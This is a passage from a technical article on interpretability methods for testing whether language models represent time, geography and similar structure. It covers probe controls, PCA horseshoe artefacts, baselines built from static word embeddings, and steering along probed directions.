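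They applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In each cell below, the first figure is for real tags and the second for random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online codelength (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so accuracy would suggest that ELMo encodes the random tags better. By codelength, the real tags are better encoded, since the random tags took about 1.7 times as many bits. Sending the tags without a probe would have taken about 5,100 kilobits. When Voita and Titov repeated the test on this layer with ten probe settings, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of them and codelength in none.

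Another version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that don't shorten the total code. On ELMo's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also uses description-length probing.

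Description length heavily penalises a probe for memorising thousands of labels, but hardly penalises it for memorising ten. If a model has one feature per century, the probe needs only a few events from each century to date the rest to within 50 years. Over 10,000 events, its codelength would be almost as short as that of a probe reading a real timeline with similar accuracy. Even when the codelength is short, the probe therefore still needs to be tested on whole centuries left out of its training data.

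### Shuffled labels

The simplest baseline is to shuffle the years among the events, refit the probe and score it again. If an analyst does this 999 times and $b$ of the shuffled datasets score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/1000$. Each refit has to repeat every choice made with the real labels, such as which layer to report. Otherwise those choices can inflate only the real score.

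Shuffling also shows that a high score on the training data is weak evidence of structure. When an unpenalised linear probe with $d$ weights and a constant term is fitted to $n$ random labels, its average training $R^2$ is $d/(n-1)$. With 4,096 weights and 5,000 events, that is 0.82. On new events, the same probe would score around −4.5 if the activations were normally distributed.

A probe that picks up almost any information about dates will score better on the true years than on completely shuffled ones, so passing this test shows only that the score is not due to chance. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their control from such tests for this reason, and they randomise tags by word rather than by example. For a timeline, the choice of shuffle depends on the claim. To test for order finer than a century, the analyst can shuffle years only among events of the same century, which preserves everything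 that century labels could supply. To test whether the centuries themselves form a line, the analyst can shuffle whole centuries and check whether the probe fits the new order just as well.

### Untrained networks

Another baseline keeps the labels but replaces the network with one that has the same architecture and random weights. The analyst runs the same inputs through it and fits the same kind of probe. If this probe does as well as the original, training did not create whatever the original probe relies on.

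Hewitt and Liang found that an untrained network is a surprisingly strong baseline. A linear probe reached 96.3% on the real tags with the untrained network and 96.6% with ELMo's second layer. With a hidden layer of 1,000 units, the probe did very slightly better on the untrained network. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the linear probe on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. The untrained network preserves each word's identity in a form that is easy to recover, and the probe can learn most tags from that.

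Voita and Titov ran a similar comparison on tasks that depend more on context. One was to name the type of a phrase, such as "bigger or deeper". The probe's accuracy was 75.9% on the word embeddings, 77.6% on an untrained layer above them and 86.4% on ELMo's trained first layer. Encoding the labels took 68 fewer kilobits with the untrained layer than with the embeddings, and 579 fewer with the trained layer. This is good evidence that training the upper layers added information about phrases, or at least made it much easier to extract.

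Both studies kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above. An analyst of place names could also randomise the embeddings. A probe on that network could still learn from fragments of names, such as "-ville" or "-stan", so its score would show how much geographic information the spelling carries. A baseline that keeps the trained embeddings shows what the later layers added to them.

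### Which distances a probe can recover

A probe can pass all these controls and still distort the geometry. Suppose the activations for four cities form a thin rectangle, 10 units long and 1 wide. A general linear probe can stretch the short side tenfold to make a square, or shear the rectangle into a slanted parallelogram. It does preserve straight lines and midpoints. If a linear probe recovers a good map of Europe, the map can therefore support the claim that the model puts one town halfway between two others, but not a claim about whether the model puts Paris closer to London than to Geneva.

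An orthogonal map, which only rotates or reflects, keeps every distance. If $V^\top V = I$, then

$$\lVert V(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 = (h_i - h_j)^\top V^\top V (h_i - h_j) = \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, applied this idea to an earlier method by Hewitt and Manning. The earlier probe learns a matrix $B$ such that $\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$ approximates the number of steps between two words in the grammatical tree of a sentence. Any matrix factors as $B = UDV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $D$ only rescales the axes. The final rotation $U$ has no effect on distances, which leaves

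$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar d \odot V^\top(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

The orthogonal structural probe rotates the activations, then multiplies each axis by its own factor from the list $\bar d$. Despite its name, it can stretch the space, because only the rotation preserves distances. Limisiewicz and Mareček show that it is mathematically equivalent to the original structural probe.

They tested the constrained probe on BERT, an early transformer. Its distances had a correlation of 0.842 with the true tree distances, compared with 0.843 for the original probe. On randomly generated trees, where a high correlation on the training data means that the probe is memorising, the constrained probe scored 0.220 and the original 0.242. Selectivity, the gap between the average correlations for real and random structures, rose from 0.673 with the original probe to 0.713 with the constrained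 one. Since the two probes can express the same distances, the improvement presumably comes from how the constraint affects training.

An analyst can inspect the factors. For tree distances, only 189 of the 1,024 were effectively above zero. If those 189 are nearly equal, the probe has selected a subspace and kept its proportions, but if some are a hundred times larger than others, much of the shape comes from the probe.

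A claim about distances needs a stricter probe, which projects onto perpendicular directions and applies one common scale. Take the ten century features at right angles again, each of length one. Their squared distances from their average add to 9. Projecting them onto the direction that puts the centuries in order, evenly spaced, captures 1 of that 9, or 11% of the variance. The direction for any other evenly spaced order captures the same amount. If the centuries lay on a straight line, the right direction would capture all the variance. The analyst can run this check on each century's average activation, which removes much of the variation unrelated to dates.

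### Waves and horseshoes

Methods that use no labels can also impose a shape. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out one case exactly. They placed politicians at even intervals on a line from left to right, with positions $x$ from 0 to 1. They then assumed that an analyst can measure only small differences accurately, and used the dissimilarity

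$$P_{ij} = 1 - e^{-|x_i - x_j|}$$

which levels off as two politicians get further apart. Multidimensional scaling, a relative of principal component analysis (PCA), looks for a few axes that reproduce such dissimilarities. The two main axes here are approximately

$$\sin\!\big(3.67(x - \tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(6.39(x - \tfrac12)\big)$$

The sine completes a little over half a wave and the cosine about one full wave. They trace a horseshoe when plotted against each other, even though the politicians differ in only one respect. An analyst would be wrong to read the vertical axis as a second political dimension.

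The order along the horseshoe can still be real. Diaconis and colleagues applied the method to 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005 and got two horseshoes, one for each party. The members' order along them mostly matched a campaign group's ratings of how liberal they were.

PCA produces similar waves, which Shinn called "phantom oscillations", from data that vary smoothly over time. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, explains that such methods optimise particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

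Small shifts in timing can have the same effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation for neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, each with its own strength $a_i$ and a small delay or advance $\tau_i$:

$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t)$$

PCA finds one component shaped like $z$ and another shaped like its slope $z'$, which rises above zero and then falls below it. Every neuron has the same single bump, yet the second component looks like an oscillation. The coordinates of an activation could behave this way if each responded to a slightly different range of years.

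### A null model for a cycle

Suppose PCA arranges the twelve months in a curve. The model might represent them as a ring, or as a line from January to December that PCA displays as a horseshoe. With only twelve points, a horseshoe is easy to mistake for a ring with a gap.

December is as close to January as February is on an even ring, but much further away on an open line. If we treat $P_{ij}$ as a squared distance, as Diaconis and colleagues do, and space the months $1/12$ apart, January on the open line is 2.7 times as far from December as from February. The eigenvalues, which measure how much each axis contributes, are about 0.07 and 0.02 for the open line, a ratio of roughly 3, whereas the sine and cosine on an even ring have equal eigenvalues.

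These figures depend on how quickly similarity fades. If it faded ten times faster, the ratio of distances on the open line would fall from 2.7 to 1.3, which noise could easily hide. The analyst therefore needs a null model fitted to the data:

1. Average the activations for each month over many sentences, and measure the distances between the averages.
2. Estimate how distance grows with the number of months between two dates, using only gaps of up to six months that do not cross New Year.
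3. Extend that curve to gaps of eleven months without letting it fall, and simulate many sets of twelve points with those distances and a realistic amount of noise.
4. Compare the real distance from December to January with the simulated ones. If it is shorter than almost all of them, the months form a ring.

Shuffling the months would be a bad null model because it destroys the smoothness as well as the ring, so an ordinary line would also beat it. A good null model removes only the property being tested and keeps whatever could produce the artefact. For example, *Stratified Palliobulbar and Midbrain Circuits Control the Timing and Acoustics*, a study of brain activity during learned vocalisations, shuffled the order of neural events but kept the bursts of firing intact, then recomputed the first principal component 1,000 times to see how well it tracked loudness by chance.

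### Finding curves in superposition

PCA has a further problem with language models, because an activation for a song also reflects its artist, genre and language. The directions of greatest variation may have little to do with its date. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, tries to recover a curve from such a mixture. Superposition here means that the contributions of different concepts add up:

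$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $z$ the release date, $\phi(z)$ the point for that date on an unknown curve, and $\eta(\xi)$ everything else.

A standard probe fixes its target in advance, usually the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year are easy to predict. It looks for a function $f$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

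$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w \lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

The last term penalises sharp bends in $f$. The function must have an average of zero and a variance of one, because otherwise $f = 0$ would give a perfect and useless fit. After finding one function, the method looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression then finds the direction $u_k$ in which activations move as each $f_k$ changes, and the estimated curve is

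$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

Modell applied the probe to Llama-2-7B with two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, keeping 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell held out half of each dataset for testing. For dates, the easiest function to predict was almost exactly the year, and its test $R^2$ closely matched that of an ordinary probe. For places, the easiest function had a higher test $R^2$ than either latitude or longitude, so this model encodes that function more clearly than the usual coordinates.

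Modell then rotated the leading functions to make each one close to zero over most of its range. The time functions separated the decades, with test $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44, and many of the space functions picked out single US states. The state functions could come from a smooth surface that bends enough for a linear probe to isolate each state, or equally from a set of on-off features for states, the rival explanation of the original maps.

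The smoothness penalty makes it hard to tell whether the model represents years along a smooth curve or with a separate, unrelated feature for each year. If the features were unrelated, all functions of the year would be about equally predictable, and the penalty alone would make the probe find a straight line first and then functions with more and more bends. The random split doesn't rule this out, because works from the same year appear in both halves. A control in the style of Hewitt and Liang would reassign the years, for instance by relabeling everything from 1963 as 1998, and refit the probe. The probe would do about as well as before if the year features were unrelated, but worse if they formed a smooth curve. The main text reports no control of this kind, and none with shuffled labels or an untrained network.

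The method also assumes that the date is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates break this assumption. Hip-hop songs, for example, are nearly all from the later decades, so part of the recovered curve could represent genre. Modell does acknowledge that the probe needs many more examples than the activations have dimensions. For the largest models, that could mean using tens of thousands of examples or first reducing the dimensions with PCA.

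To test whether the model uses the estimated curve, Modell added points on it to the activations for 1,400 titles and measured how often the model then gave an answer within two years of the target. This worked to some extent in the first half of the network and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The best layer was between 8 and 14, depending on the work's decade. The main text gives no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the effect depends on the shape of the curve.

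If a timeline passes the controls in this section, the activations contain it in the form the analyst stated, whether an order, a set of distances or a curve. The timeline may still have come from the statistics of text, and passing these controls doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

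## Ruling out structure already present in word statistics

An analyst can check whether a timeline came from the statistics of text by fitting the same kind of probe, on the same names, to static word embeddings such as Word2Vec or GloVe. For a name like "Lake Geneva", the analyst averages the fixed vectors for "lake" and "Geneva". Anything the probe recovers from that average was available from word associations alone, because no network processed the name.

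A probe's score on static word embeddings shows the minimum that text statistics can supply. These embeddings give "sharp" the same vector in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit", while a language model learns from far more text and can store richer associations of the same kind. If a probe scores higher on the model's activations than on the embeddings, the extra accuracy may still come from word associations.

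The idea is older than large language models. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, measured how similar the newspaper contexts of the 50 largest US cities were. They used these similarities to lay the cities out in space, and the positions correlated with real longitude and latitude. Gatti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the layout was only relative, so it could not distinguish north from south. A probe doesn't have this problem because the analyst gives it the coordinates of the places it is trained on.

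*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared Word2Vec with the early transformers BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Word2Vec often had the lowest error in predicting coordinates, although average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the study covered only small models and a few hundred cities, but they did not test static embeddings on their own datasets, which were much larger.

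### Four published results, repeated with word vectors

Barenholtz did so for two of those datasets, world places and historical figures. He also tested two claims from 2026 about internal states. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported a direction for pain in 25 open-weight models, and Sofroniew and colleagues had reported directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

He used the same kind of linear decoder as each original study. He also reused the original places, people and pain sentences, and for places and people he kept the original split into training and test data. The emotion stories were never released, so he used 709 stories that another researcher had generated from the same prompt with a different model, which makes the emotion result a looser comparison.

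On the two full datasets, static embeddings reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.88 and 0.79 for Llama-2-7B. Averaging Llama's input embeddings over all tokens of a name did about as well as the static embeddings. Most of the model's advantage therefore comes from how its layers process the name.

Some of that advantage may come from working out which place or person a name refers to. An averaged vector for "Birmingham" mixes the cities in England and Alabama. Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares representations on the places and people that have such a vector.

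| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
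| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the article vectors and Llama-2-7B have statistically indistinguishable $R^2$ values. For places, Barenholtz's claim that the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B holds only for $R^2$. Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few enormous misses can offset a large improvement on typical places.

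The article vectors also have two advantages over the language models. First, the analyst has already picked the right article, whereas a language model has to infer the referent from the name. Second, the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets, and reflect links between articles as well as nearby words. Their scores show how well a probe can do using fixed associations once the referent is known, but they don't show that Llama gets its answers that way.

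Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors track location. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. These words contain no coordinates, but the correlation between a single word and latitude or longitude reached 0.45.

### The gap that remains

Most of Llama's remaining advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within countries, its predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Barenholtz stresses that this finer ordering adds little accuracy. But order within countries has little effect on $R^2$, even though it distinguishes a map from a list of countries.

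Barenholtz then took Llama's activations without the country information and removed everything that a linear model could predict from the remaining differences between static vectors. A new probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. Llama-2-7B therefore has some local geography that these word vectors lack.

In the same test on historical figures, the correlation within centuries was 0.13 after removing century labels and 0.03 after also removing the static part. These results show little sign of a timeline finer than centuries.

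When whole continents were held out of the probe's training data, static embeddings and Llama-2-7B both did worse than guessing the average. But when long periods were held out, GloVe scored −0.11 for year of death and Llama scored 0.19, so Llama had a small advantage in placing people from an unfamiliar period.

### Controls that word vectors also pass

Researchers often try to rule out an explanation based on word statistics by showing that simple word counts cannot account for the structure, or by removing the most obvious words. Barenholtz found that static embeddings pass several of these controls.

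The pain study used sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger" alongside controls describing fear, sadness or neutral situations. AUC, the standard score, is the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence ranks above a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5. The best keyword method in an independent review scored 0.73, and the reviewers concluded that vocabulary did not explain the separation. Averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, and the language models scored 0.91 to 1.00. Keyword counts were too weak a control because they don't capture associations between different words.

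For emotions, the original prompt told the writer never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, but the stories could still contain other words associated with it. In one story about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. On held-out topics in the replacement stories, predictions from averaged word vectors were correct 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing among the twelve emotions. In a separate test on human-written Reddit comments, excluding every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

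Static embeddings also reproduced the evidence that the pain direction is distinct from fear. In the language models, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.12 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). But the pain direction is computed by subtracting an average that includes the fear sentences, which lowers the cosine. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured both directions relative to neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. With GloVe's static embeddings, it rose from 0.05 to 0.61.

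The word vectors failed one important control, separating pain only weakly from intense positive experiences (AUC 0.66 to 0.71), while all 25 language models reportedly separated the two. The original studies also found that adding these directions to activations changed the models' behaviour, and comparing probes cannot explain or refute that finding.

### Measuring what activations add

Subtracting the embeddings' score from the activations' score is not always a fair measure of what the network added, because the two may contain different parts of the same property. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the probe both at once. If $B$ is the baseline vector and $h$ the activation, their measure is

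$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where the brackets join two vectors end to end and the zeros stand in for the missing activation.

Suppose events fall evenly into the four half-centuries between 1800 and 2000, so identifying the right one takes 2 bits. A probe on the static embeddings can recover only the century, which is 1 bit. A probe on the activations can recover only whether an event came in the first or second half of its century, also 1 bit. Subtracting the first score from the second gives $1 - 1 = 0$, as if the network had contributed nothing. But a probe with both vectors can identify the half-century, so the conditional score is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit.

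The difference was smaller in Hewitt and colleagues' own experiments. For parts of speech in ELMo, the recurrent model from the earlier control tasks, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half the apparent decline between the layers therefore came from information that the word embeddings could supply.

Barenholtz's results allow a similar calculation for Llama-2-7B. Its activations predicted year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.78, GloVe scored 0.50, and adding static vectors to the activations left the score at 0.78. The conditional score is therefore about $0.78 - 0.50 = 0.28$. This equals the simple difference between the activation and GloVe scores because the activations contain nearly everything a linear probe can get from the word vectors.

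The 0.28 could come from a finer timeline or just from better sorting into centuries. Using century labels as the baseline would not show which, because the labels alone explain 99.6% of the variance in year of death, so $R^2$ has almost no room to increase.

### Why twelve months form a circle

These comparisons show that word statistics contain geography and dates, but they don't explain why a linear probe can recover them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive an explanation from the single assumption that how often two words appear near each other depends only on the distance between the things they name. Under this assumption, January and March appear near each other about as often as June and August, after adjusting for how common each word is.

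Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. The theory uses a normalised measure of co-occurrence:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

$M$ is zero if the words co-occur as often as chance predicts. If neighbouring months co-occur 1.67 times as often as that, $M$ is 0.5.

Suppose $M$ roughly halves with each month of separation around the year. For gaps of zero to six months, $M$ is 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03. In a twelve-by-twelve table of these values, each row is the row above shifted one place along.

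Algorithms like Word2Vec approximately choose vectors whose dot products reproduce the largest patterns in this table. These patterns are its eigenvectors, lists of twelve numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. To find one, number the months $m = 0$ to 11 and give each the value $\cos(30m°)$. For any month $m$, the months $g$ places before and after it have the same co-occurrence with it, and their values add up to

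$$\cos(30(m+g)°) + \cos(30(m-g)°) = 2\cos(30g°)\cos(30m°)$$

Every pair therefore contributes a multiple of $\cos(30m°)$, so the whole sum is also a multiple of $\cos(30m°)$. In this example, applying the table to the wave multiplies it by 1.95. The same argument works for the matching sine wave and for waves with two or more cycles a year. Faster waves have smaller multipliers, here 1.00 for two cycles a year and 0.60 for three.

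Each wave contributes to the embeddings in proportion to the square root of its multiplier, so the vector for month $m$ is about

$$(0.57\cos 30m°,\; 0.57\sin 30m°,\; 0.41\cos 60m°,\; 0.41\sin 60m°,\; \dots)$$

The first two coordinates place the months in order around a circle. The next two trace a circle twice as the months run through the year, which bends the original circle into a saddle when we plot it in three dimensions. The circle follows from the shifted rows, and nothing in the algorithm refers to a calendar.

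Years don't wrap around, so their waves fit an open line and the curve has two ends. With a suitable rate of fading, the equations give the same sine and cosine as the horseshoe of politicians in the previous section.

### Reading coordinates from waves

A linear probe can add waves together to approximate a straight line. In the example, a probe trained to output the month's number from 1 to 12 gets an $R^2$ of 0.63 from the first two coordinates, 0.79 from the first four and 0.88 from the first six. It needs many coordinates because the numbers drop from 12 to 1 between December and January, where the circle has no break. For years, by contrast, the first wave alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.97 if similarity fades as it did for the politicians.

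Karkada and colleagues prove a general version for evenly spaced items in a domain that wraps around, provided that slower waves are stronger. Using the leading $r$ components in a domain with $D$ dimensions, the best linear probe has a squared error, relative to the total variance, that shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^2 \sim r^{-1/D}$$

Halving this bound takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. In one of Gurnee and Tegmark's checks, a few leading components of Llama's activations were enough to recover the order of places and events, but word statistics of this kind would produce the same result.

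### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence of two months, or of two years, depended mainly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. In the embeddings, the months formed a circle, the years formed an open curve, and the leading components for US states varied slowly across the map. Activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, showed similar shapes. For the years 1900 to 2020, the training error of a probe on the word embeddings fell with the number of components about as the theory predicts.

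The researchers also set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in order around a circle. Other words reflect the season too, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. So an analyst can't rule out word statistics by deleting the sentences that mention two of the items together.

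Word statistics can produce categories as well as smooth curves. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) prove that if words closer together in a tree of concepts co-occur more often, the leading components separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in word embeddings and in the vectors Gemma uses to score possible next tokens. A hierarchy of features for continents and countries, the main alternative to a map, could therefore also come from word statistics.

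The proofs apply to word embeddings, and the evidence for language models is that their activations have similar shapes. This is suggestive, but a network that learned the calendar in some other way would probably also place the months in a circle. A stronger test would be to train language models on text with altered word co-occurrence statistics and check whether their geometry changes to match.

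Some departures from a perfect circle or curve are more informative than the shapes themselves. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses at unusual length. "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, "May" stayed out of place through all the layers when it was the only word in the prompt, but moved towards its proper position when the prompt began "The month of the year is". Static embeddings cannot make that correction, so it comes from the network's use of context.

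### Inherited structure and its use

If a probe works nearly as well on static embeddings as on a language model's activations, its success is no longer good evidence that the model has built a representation of the world beyond word associations. But the model may still have a map and use it. For example, it could learn the circle of months from text, then find the month five months after November by moving 150° around the circle. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models seem to compute with such shapes.

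Conversely, Llama may never use the order within countries that goes beyond what GloVe supplies.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model that assigns the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. The text a model learns to predict may therefore determine some of the model's linear structure, whatever algorithm the model uses internally. Real models never assign exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem applies to them only approximately.

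Barenholtz recommends separating fixed associations from computation by using items whose described place or date conflicts with the words around them. For example, "They moved the statue from Lisbon to Osaka" and "They moved the statue from Osaka to Lisbon" have identical averaged word vectors, so no probe on those averages can identify where the statue is now. If a probe on the model's activations can, the model has computed something beyond averaged associations. The activations might still encode only the last city mentioned, so the sentences should also vary in word order and phrasing.

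The distortions could be used in a version of Ernest Davis's test for matching errors. If a model's activations had the same kinks at the world wars as the Wikipedia embeddings, and the model made corresponding errors about the gaps between years, it would probably have inherited the timeline from text and also be using it to compute its answers.

Researchers could split each activation into the part that static embeddings predict and the remainder, change each part by the same amount, and compare the effects on the model's answers to questions about distance or date. If only changes to the predicted part altered the answers, the model would be using structure that the static embeddings already supply. If changes to the remainder also altered the answers in the expected direction, the model would be using structure that the static embeddings do not supply.

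## Intervening on the recovered direction

Each of these experiments moves an activation along some direction and tests whether the model's answers change. The result depends on where the analyst intervenes, how far they move the activation, and which direction they choose. A probe can decode a date best from a direction that the rest of the network does not use.

### The procedure and its controls

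Suppose a probe has found a direction for people's year of birth in a language model's activations. To test whether the model uses it, the analyst can:

1. choose the layer and token using one group of people, and run the test on another
2. ablate the direction by setting every person's position along it to the average, and check whether answers about birth years get worse
3. steer along the direction both ways at several strengths, and check whether the answers move later or earlier to match
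4. repeat the steering with random vectors of the same length
5. ask about attributes that should stay the same, such as the person's nationality
6. ask questions that depend on the year of birth without asking for it, such as whether the person could have fought in the First World War

The layer and token matter because information moves through the network. When the prompt is "In what year was Karl Popper born?", the early layers gather information about Popper at the last token of his name. Attention later copies some of it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. An edit at that name token in a late layer would come after this copying, so it might have no effect, even along the right direction.

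The strength of a push also needs a scale. It can be measured as a fraction of the activation's length or compared with the range that real inputs cover. If real people's positions along the direction run from −4 to 4, moving someone from −3 to 3 tests how the model handles a value it normally encounters, while moving them to 40 puts them far outside that range.

Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much damage any change of that size would do. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any chosen direction, so adding one hardly changes a person's position along the birth-year direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control when looking for directions that determine the language a model writes in. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model with 24 layers, steering from English towards Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4%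 of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of equal length. Steering the final layer also produced Chinese, but the text tended to become repetitive, so the analyst also has to check that the output still makes sense.

Indirect questions also guard against vectors that only make a particular token more likely. Near the end of the network, activations largely reflect which token will come next. If the test is to ask the model for Popper's birth year, a vector that just raised the probability of "1980" would pass, even if it had nothing to do with how the model stores dates. But that vector would not make the model answer that Popper was born too late to fight in the First World War.

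### Decoding weights and encoding patterns

A small example shows how the best direction for decoding can be useless for steering. Suppose a network holds two numbers about each event,

$$h_1 = z + \varepsilon, \qquad h_2 = 0.1z$$

where $z$ is the date, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Later layers read $h_1$ and ignore $h_2$.

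A probe without a penalty puts weights of 0 on $h_1$ and 10 on $h_2$. Its prediction, $10h_2 = z$, is perfect even on new events, so testing on held-out data does not reveal a problem. But steering along this direction changes only $h_2$, which has no effect on the output. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the model encodes the date but never uses it.

Ridge regression penalises large weights, and reading the date from $h_2$ takes a weight of 10. The table shows the effect of increasing the penalty $\lambda$ relative to the number of examples $n$. The last column gives the change in $h_1$ from a push of length 1 along the probe's direction.

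| $\lambda/n$ | Weight on $h_1$ | Weight on $h_2$ | $R^2$ | Change in $h_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The probe gets worse at decoding the date as its direction gets better for steering.

Researchers who study brain recordings already knew about this problem. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two sensors. One picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, so both sensors get equally large weights even though the second picks up none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

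Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a decoder's weights, which are a recipe for extracting a signal, from its pattern, which describes how the signal shows up in each measurement. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, weights of (0, 10) give a pattern of (1, 0.1), which points almost entirely along $h_1$. For any probe fitted without a penalty, $\Sigma w$ is simply the covariance of each coordinate with the date. Ridge weights approach the same direction as the penalty grows.

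The pattern is a good default for steering. Adding $\delta a$ to an activation raises $h_1$ by $\delta$ and $h_2$ by $0.1\delta$, as a date $\delta$ later would on average, so it works whichever of the two numbers the later layers use. However, the pattern also includes anything else that varies with the date, such as a song's genre, which is one reason to check whether steering changes other attributes.

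### Probes that decode and do not steer

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found this failure in real networks. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other, so the fit sets each component's weight separately:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the property and $\sigma^2$ is the component's variance. In a sample of $n$ examples, even an unrelated component covaries with the property by chance, typically by $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the property's standard deviation. Without a penalty, the component's weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which grows as $\sigma$ shrinks.

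For example, take 8,000 people and scale their birth years to a standard deviation of 1. An unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a genuine correlation of 0.5 with birth year gets a weight of only 0.25. With a penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the two weights fall to about 0.0001 and 0.19.

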